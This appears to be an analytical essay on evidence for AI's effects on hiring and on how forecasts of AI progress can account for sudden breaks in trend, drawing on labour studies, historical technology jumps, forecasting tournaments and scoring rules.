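The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, also attributes missing jobs in the United States to people never being hired. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are predicted growth that never happened, so more than half of the shortfall depends on how the analyst extends the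 old trend. The institute names AI as a possible cause.

### Where researchers find little effect

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. It used household surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

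| Canadian workers | Hiring rate in 2022 | Hiring rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–29, low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Aged 15–29, jobs AI might replace | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell by about 18 percent in jobs with low exposure but only 6 percent in vulnerable ones, the opposite of the French pattern. Hiring for coding jobs did drop sharply, but the hiring rate had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The decline is far larger when measured from 2021 than from 2022. Using a 2019 baseline, the Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had more difficulty getting highly exposed jobs, while separation rates stayed about equal.

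In 2025, 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe. If AI use alone were enough to reduce youth employment, Norway should have been among the first countries where it fell. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers in Norway used three methods and found no evidence that young workers were particularly vulnerable. Employers' ability to replace beginners may also depend on labour law, the local mix of industries and what they use AI for.

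*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, looked for disruption across the whole workforce. It compared changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with those after earlier technologies such as the internet, and found no discernible disruption in the first 33 months. This method could detect a large movement of workers between occupations, but fewer hires in a small age group would hardly change the overall mix.

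The studies also measure exposure differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use ratings made with GPT-4. The French researchers used agents running Claude Opus 4.7 to score 16,740 skills, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, and lowered the scores of tasks that depend on experience or human contact. A senior job can therefore count as highly exposed in one study and much less so in another. In the American data, though, five alternative measures gave qualitatively similar results.

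### How large a gap could a household survey detect?

Some studies may miss a real effect because their samples are too small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey, very noisy for young workers in particular occupations. They also compared ADP's data with the annual American Community Survey (ACS), which is much larger than the CPS. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the ACS. The 95 percent interval for the ACS estimate ran from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead.

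That interval implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. The ACS public file covers about 3.4 million people a year, while the CPS reaches about 100,000 a month, one thirty-fourth as many. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the same gap measured between two single months of the CPS would have a standard error of about 10 points. A gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the 5 percent level.

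Averaging over 12 months before and after cuts the error only roughly in half, because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly. A year of interviews covers about 3.4 times as many households as a single month.

| Record | Gap detectable four times in five | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, single months | 27 points | About a month |
| CPS, 12-month averages | 15 points | Most of a year |
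| ACS | 5 points | A year or more |
| ADP payrolls | 10 points | About two months |

These are rough estimates, and the ADP figure reflects variation among occupations rather than chance in which people were sampled. By mid-2026, ADP's data showed a gap of about 20 points. A gap that size would have only a slightly better than even chance of being statistically significant in a comparison of two single CPS months. A smaller national gap could easily go unnoticed for years.

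However, noise can't explain the difference between ADP and the ACS, because 13.2 points is far outside the ACS interval. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the youth gap is 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the ACS. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but its size in the ADP sample is a poor guide to the whole economy. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 ACS may account for part of the remaining difference.

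### More code, but few extra releases

Bottlenecks like those in AI research also appear to limit software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

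At the upper figure, coding activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may improve products, and some may never reach a user. Testing, review and deciding what to build can all limit the number of releases.

This makes a break harder to detect further along the chain from code to revenue. If each series had a standard error of 15 percent, the rise in coding activity would be 12 standard errors and the rise in releases only 2. If a new tool removed the bottlenecks, output could rise suddenly, and an analyst who watched only coding activity would miss the cause.

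### Looking for a break in the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for a much larger change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). A *singularity* here means that economic growth keeps accelerating as computers and other capital take over from human labour. It depends on how easily capital can replace workers, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, s. In a standard model of production,

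capital's share/labour's share = c·(K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

K/L is the amount of capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of national income and labour 60 percent, and capital per worker doubles. If s is 1.25, capital's share rises to 43 percent. If s is 0.8, it falls to 36 percent, because workers are scarcer relative to capital and become more valuable. Adding capital without adding workers can keep growth accelerating only in the first case.

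Nordhaus checked whether capital's share of income was rising, whether productivity growth was accelerating, and whether information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data predate ChatGPT. A rising capital share would also be ambiguous evidence, since weaker competition or higher property prices can cause it.

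More recent estimates don't clearly show that the productivity test has turned positive. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The investment boom is very large, but most of the money pays for imports, which don't count towards GDP. The gain is about 0.6 percent if the accompanying rise in the stock market is included. These gains come from spending on AI, and they would occur even if the finished data centres did nothing useful. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

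A productivity boom would take years to confirm. Suppose productivity growth averages 1.5 percent a year and varies by 1.2 points from year to year. If AI doubled the average to 3 percent, an analyst who knew the old average exactly would need about five years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If AI added only half a point, the analyst would need about 45 years. An explosive acceleration would show up sooner, but by then many narrower data series should already have changed.

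### Has anyone forecast a sudden loss of jobs?

The AI-LERT indicator, from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, comes closest to a warning system. It tracks vacancies registered with France's public employment service and compares occupations within each sector. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that exposure to AI had no significant relationship with vacancies before ChatGPT, and that a gap appeared in the third quarter of 2023. Three years later, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower vacancy growth. The figure was 10.8 percent in Germany and 10.2 percent in Sweden.

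Vacancies are a plausible leading indicator because employers advertise before they hire. But AI-LERT found that vacancies fell similarly for jobs requiring more than four years' experience and jobs requiring less than one, while the Banque de France found that the hiring gap nearly disappeared among older workers. These results may differ because required experience is not the same as age, or because AI changes how often vacancies lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to post jobs they are less intent on filling.

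The indicator also has no record of successful forecasts. It measures a decline that is already under way and gives no probability or date for a sudden loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly updates of their own series but state that they make no predictions. None of the other labour studies described here has forecast an abrupt loss of jobs.

Extending the hiring trends would not supply such a forecast. If 30 percent of a firm's young employees leave each year, stopping all hiring can shrink that group by at most 30 percent in the first year. A faster fall would require layoffs or more resignations, and the American and French data so far show fewer departures. Unemployment claims might show a rise in layoffs sooner than employment totals, and one study of Californian claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates. But there has been no wave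 of AI layoffs, so analysts have had no chance to learn how much warning these claims or falling vacancies would give.

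## How should a forecast allow for a shift that it cannot date?

A forecaster who sees no sign of a coming shift can still give it a probability. Forecasters often start with the *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. AI's record contains only one or two changes of pace, so they also look at the history of other technologies.

### Sudden progress in other technologies

AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for jumps and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump *robust* if the new value lay well outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years.

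| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
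| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five were robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years, such as the Burj Khalifa's effect on building height. The other 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, and often more than a hundred, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for such a gap to be remarkable.

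Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. But no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so improvements in aircraft speed had no effect on the Atlantic record. When aeroplanes finally had the range, Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

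Grace thinks an attentive observer could have predicted the similar jump with missiles. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the record for delivering a weapon across it was 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so the record was bound to jump once they had the range. This kind of forecast depends on knowing the threshold, which forecasters of AI's effects rarely do.

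Progress can be faster after a jump than before it, as it was with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at low temperatures. The record for the highest working temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate. A forecast that treated the discovery as a one-time jump would soon have been too low again.

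This pattern seems to be common. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Forecasters who have just seen a jump need to know how often a jump comes with a change of pace. Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump, and 14 of those 20 (70 percent) had a sharp change of pace that coincided with one. Only one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp change of pace. The chance that any particular jump starts a faster trend is probably lower than 70 percent, because the 20 trends contained 88 jumps. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking.

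### Why the counts give no simple annual rate

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large robust jump in 12 of them, or 32 percent. It treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar trends because it chose trends that people suspected of containing jumps. But it searched only a short period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside that period. The ten events behind these jumps also overlap in subject, since four concern speed across the Atlantic.

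The rate of large robust jumps depends heavily on how it is counted. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02 percent a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data. The rate per new data point is 1.4 percent. The public ECI record has been broken about seven times a year since September 2024, so 1.4 percent per record would mean about 9 percent a year, roughly 90 times the 0.1 percent for the average trend.

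None of these rates applies directly to AI. At the current pace of about 14 points a year, a jump equal to a hundred years of progress on the ECI would be 1,400 points, whereas the jump that came with reasoning models equaled about nine months of progress. Changes of pace are a closer comparison, and historical changes often more than doubled the pace. Growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year in 1956. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 to 43 years after the invention of the printing press.

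For AI itself, one change of pace in about four years suggests a 22 percent chance of another in any given year, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 74 percent. A forecaster's choice of 20 percent is therefore a judgement, consistent with the data but not established by it.

### Adding the risk of a break

Suppose that an index rises by 15 points a year, and that at the start of each year there is a 20 percent chance that the pace doubles for good. It can double only once. Over two years there are three possible outcomes:

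- The pace never doubles (0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent), and the index gains 30 points.
- It doubles at the start of the second year (0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent), and the gain is 15 + 30 = 45 points.
- It doubles at the start of the first year (20 percent), and the gain is 60 points.

The mean is 0.64 × 30 + 0.16 × 45 + 0.20 × 60 = 38.4 points. In general, if the yearly chance is p, the mean is 30 + 45p − 15p².

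| Yearly chance of doubling | Gain of 30 | Gain of 45 | Gain of 60 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30.0 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 32.2 |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 10% | 34.4 |
| 20% | 64% | 16% | 20% | 38.4 |
| 40% | 36% | 24% | 40% | 45.6 |

Neither the mean nor the median describes this forecast well. No possible outcome is close to the mean of 38.4 points, and the median stays at 30 until the yearly chance of a break reaches 29 percent, so two forecasters with the same median could disagree greatly about that chance. The chance of passing a level that matters is more useful. For example, a regulator might need new rules after a gain of 50 points. The chance of such a gain within two years is 20 percent under this forecast and zero under the unbroken trend.

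Real scores also contain noise. If its standard deviation is 5 points, a forecaster who ignores breaks would give a 90 percent interval of about 22 to 38 points. With a 20 percent yearly chance of doubling, that interval would contain the actual gain only 59 percent of the time.

The size of the break matters as much as its probability. If the pace tripled instead of doubling, the mean gain would rise from 38.4 to 46.8 points, slightly above the mean for a 40 percent yearly chance of doubling. The forecast should include slowdowns too. Adding a 10 percent yearly chance that the pace halves, and allowing only one change in total, lowers the mean from 38.4 to 36.1 points and the chance that the old trend continues from 64 to 49 percent.

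The longer a forecast runs, the more likely the trend is to break during it. Ho and colleagues extended their trend for three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that automated research or slower growth in computing power could change the trend. If the pace has a 20 percent chance of changing each year, it has only a 51 percent chance of staying the same for three years.

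Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a break matters more over longer periods. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 5 percent or 40 percent. Using the average, 22.5 percent, gives an 8 percent chance of ten years without a break. The correct method is to calculate that chance for each rate and then average the results. The chance is 60 percent at the lower rate and 0.6 percent at the higher one, which averages to 30 percent. Over two years, the two methods differ by only about 3 percentage points.

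### How forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasters have often expected too little progress on benchmarks. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but the best model scored 50 percent.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Some of its 169 participants were experts in relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to AI developments that later occurred.

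| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast had machines removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general reluctance to predict change.

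On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total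 of three different problems, so the five that GPT-5.2 solved were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April 2026 of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so the forecasters were partly misjudging what AI could already do.

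Some forecasts were high enough. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The May update to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had already passed the median human expert when given 32 hours, though on only five of the seven tasks.

### What backtests can reveal

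Mechanical forecasts are easier to test because analysts can backtest them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six procedures on 38 models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones.

Predicting a leading model's benchmark score directly from its release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability first and then converting it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve worked better. The error was 8.2 points when general ability was estimated from the model's other benchmark results, and 9.5 points when it was estimated from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

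Using Chatbot Arena ratings, Pimpale and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that the best systems would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was slightly too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, because they had fitted the curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era and reasoning might speed up progress.

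The forecast dates also had wide ranges. The central date for the best systems to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For human expert level on RE-Bench, the central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend further after the central date than before it. The risk of a speed-up would add probability at the early end.

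A backtest like this can't show how well a procedure handles breaks. Some test periods lasted only two months. If there is a 20 percent chance of a break each year, a two-month period has about a 4 percent chance of containing one. Nearly all the errors in the backtest therefore come from periods of steady progress, and an interval based on those errors will be too narrow over several years.

Ho and colleagues' test from September 2024 is more informative because every record after their cutoff came from a reasoning model. Their line was still only slightly too low. A change of pace causes limited error in a short forecast. Epoch AI found a slope of 8.3 points a year before its 2024 break and 15.5 after it, so someone using the old slope would be 7 points too low after one year and 22 points too low after three.

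### Forecasts of faster AI research

Many forecasters had expected less acceleration before METR reported in November 2026 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to the commentator Zvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Todd had thought it was too early to call the gains of early 2026 an acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's report changed some experts' minds.

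These forecasts may be less wrong than they look, because the low end of METR's range, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's. METR's estimate also covers every cause of the speed-up at one company, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution to progress in general.

The most precise forecast came from a pilot survey in which METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. They asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

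The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. The gap between their first forecasts therefore came mainly from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Experts put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, at over 18 percent, and superforecasters put each below 0.5 percent.

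No one can score the pilot yet, because its deadline is 2029 and a doubling at one company would not meet its definition. Its samples were also tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Wrong about the trend, or surprised by a break?

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster expected less than the existing trend implied, or because the trend changed afterwards. Comparing the forecast with a simple extrapolation separates the two:

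outcome − forecast = (outcome − trend) + (trend − forecast)

Suppose the trend implies a gain of 30 points, a forecaster predicts 22, and the pace doubles after a year, which brings the gain to 45. The forecast is 23 points too low. Eight of those points come from expecting less than the trend, and 15 come from the break. The gap between the outcome and the trend also includes noise, so a single miss does not prove there was a break.

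Ho and colleagues' test contains only the second kind of error, because it used the trend itself as the forecast. The panel, by contrast, seems to have expected time horizons to grow at a pace that was already out of date. If the horizon doubled every 212 days, METR's original long-run estimate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If it doubled every 131 days, METR's later estimate for the period since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. The comparison is approximate, because METR estimated both rates for 50 percent success.

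The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success. Even at the slower doubling time, models would reach that horizon by about September 2027, so the experts must have given considerable weight to a slowdown. The superforecasters' median, 2028, was closer to the trend.

The 2021 forecast for MATH is harder to classify. The benchmark was only months old, so there was hardly any trend to extend. A forecaster who knew that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve might have expected a rapid rise even without a break, but might not have known when it would come.

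Misses of the first kind are easier to fix. Forecasters can start from the recent trend and give a reason for each departure from it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR concluded that forecasts of software abilities made on 14 January looked much too conservative a month later, with ten months of the year left. Checking this early lets a forecaster correct the starting point, though a rapid rise in one month could still be a temporary jump.

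### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a version called the Brier Index, on which always guessing 50 percent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

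When an event is rare, it takes many forecasts to rank forecasters reliably. Suppose a break has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year, and one forecaster correctly says 5 percent every year while another says 0.1 percent. In a year without a break, the first has a squared error of 0.0025 and the second almost zero, so the overconfident forecaster does better. In a year with a break, the errors are 0.90 and 0.998. The first forecaster does better on average, but by only 0.0024 a year, and it would take about 300 independent forecasts for that difference to be twice its standard error. There is a 60 percent chance that ten years pass without a break, and the overconfident forecaster would then lead throughout.

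The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes false certainty more. If a break occurs, the forecaster who said 0.1 percent scores −6.9 and the one who said 5 percent scores −3.0. Using this score reduces the forecasts needed to about 140, still far more than the record of AI progress can supply. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of its mechanical rules partly to questions about unlikely events that did not occur. That success doesn't show that assuming no change is safe when a break would be harmful.

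Asking more questions helps only if the answers are independent. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress in general contributed to all four outcomes, so the amount of evidence is closer to what one or two questions would provide. People's accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk.

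Good benchmark forecasts can't settle wider disputes about AI, such as when it will reach human level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI could predict the same scores and still expect it to arrive much later.

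A single deadline also hides errors in timing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI did so in September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast gets the same score as if the solution had come in 2039. Asking for probabilities at several dates would show who expected it early.

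A forecast also depends on how its question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on a public forecasting site, shows a 26.5 percent chance of a solution before 2030, based on 17 forecasters. A solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof, so the question could resolve well after the mathematical breakthrough. A question about a change of pace must likewise specify the index, the earlier period for comparison and how long the faster pace must last.

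Scoring the whole range of predicted outcomes uses more information than scoring a yes-or-no question about a break. In the two-year example, with noise of 5 points, one forecast includes a 20 percent yearly chance of doubling and the other assumes the old trend will continue. The forecast with break risk assigns 0.64 times as much probability as the other to a gain of 30 points, and 15 times as much to a gain of 45 points. On the logarithmic score, it does better on average if gains of 45 points occur more than about one time in seven.
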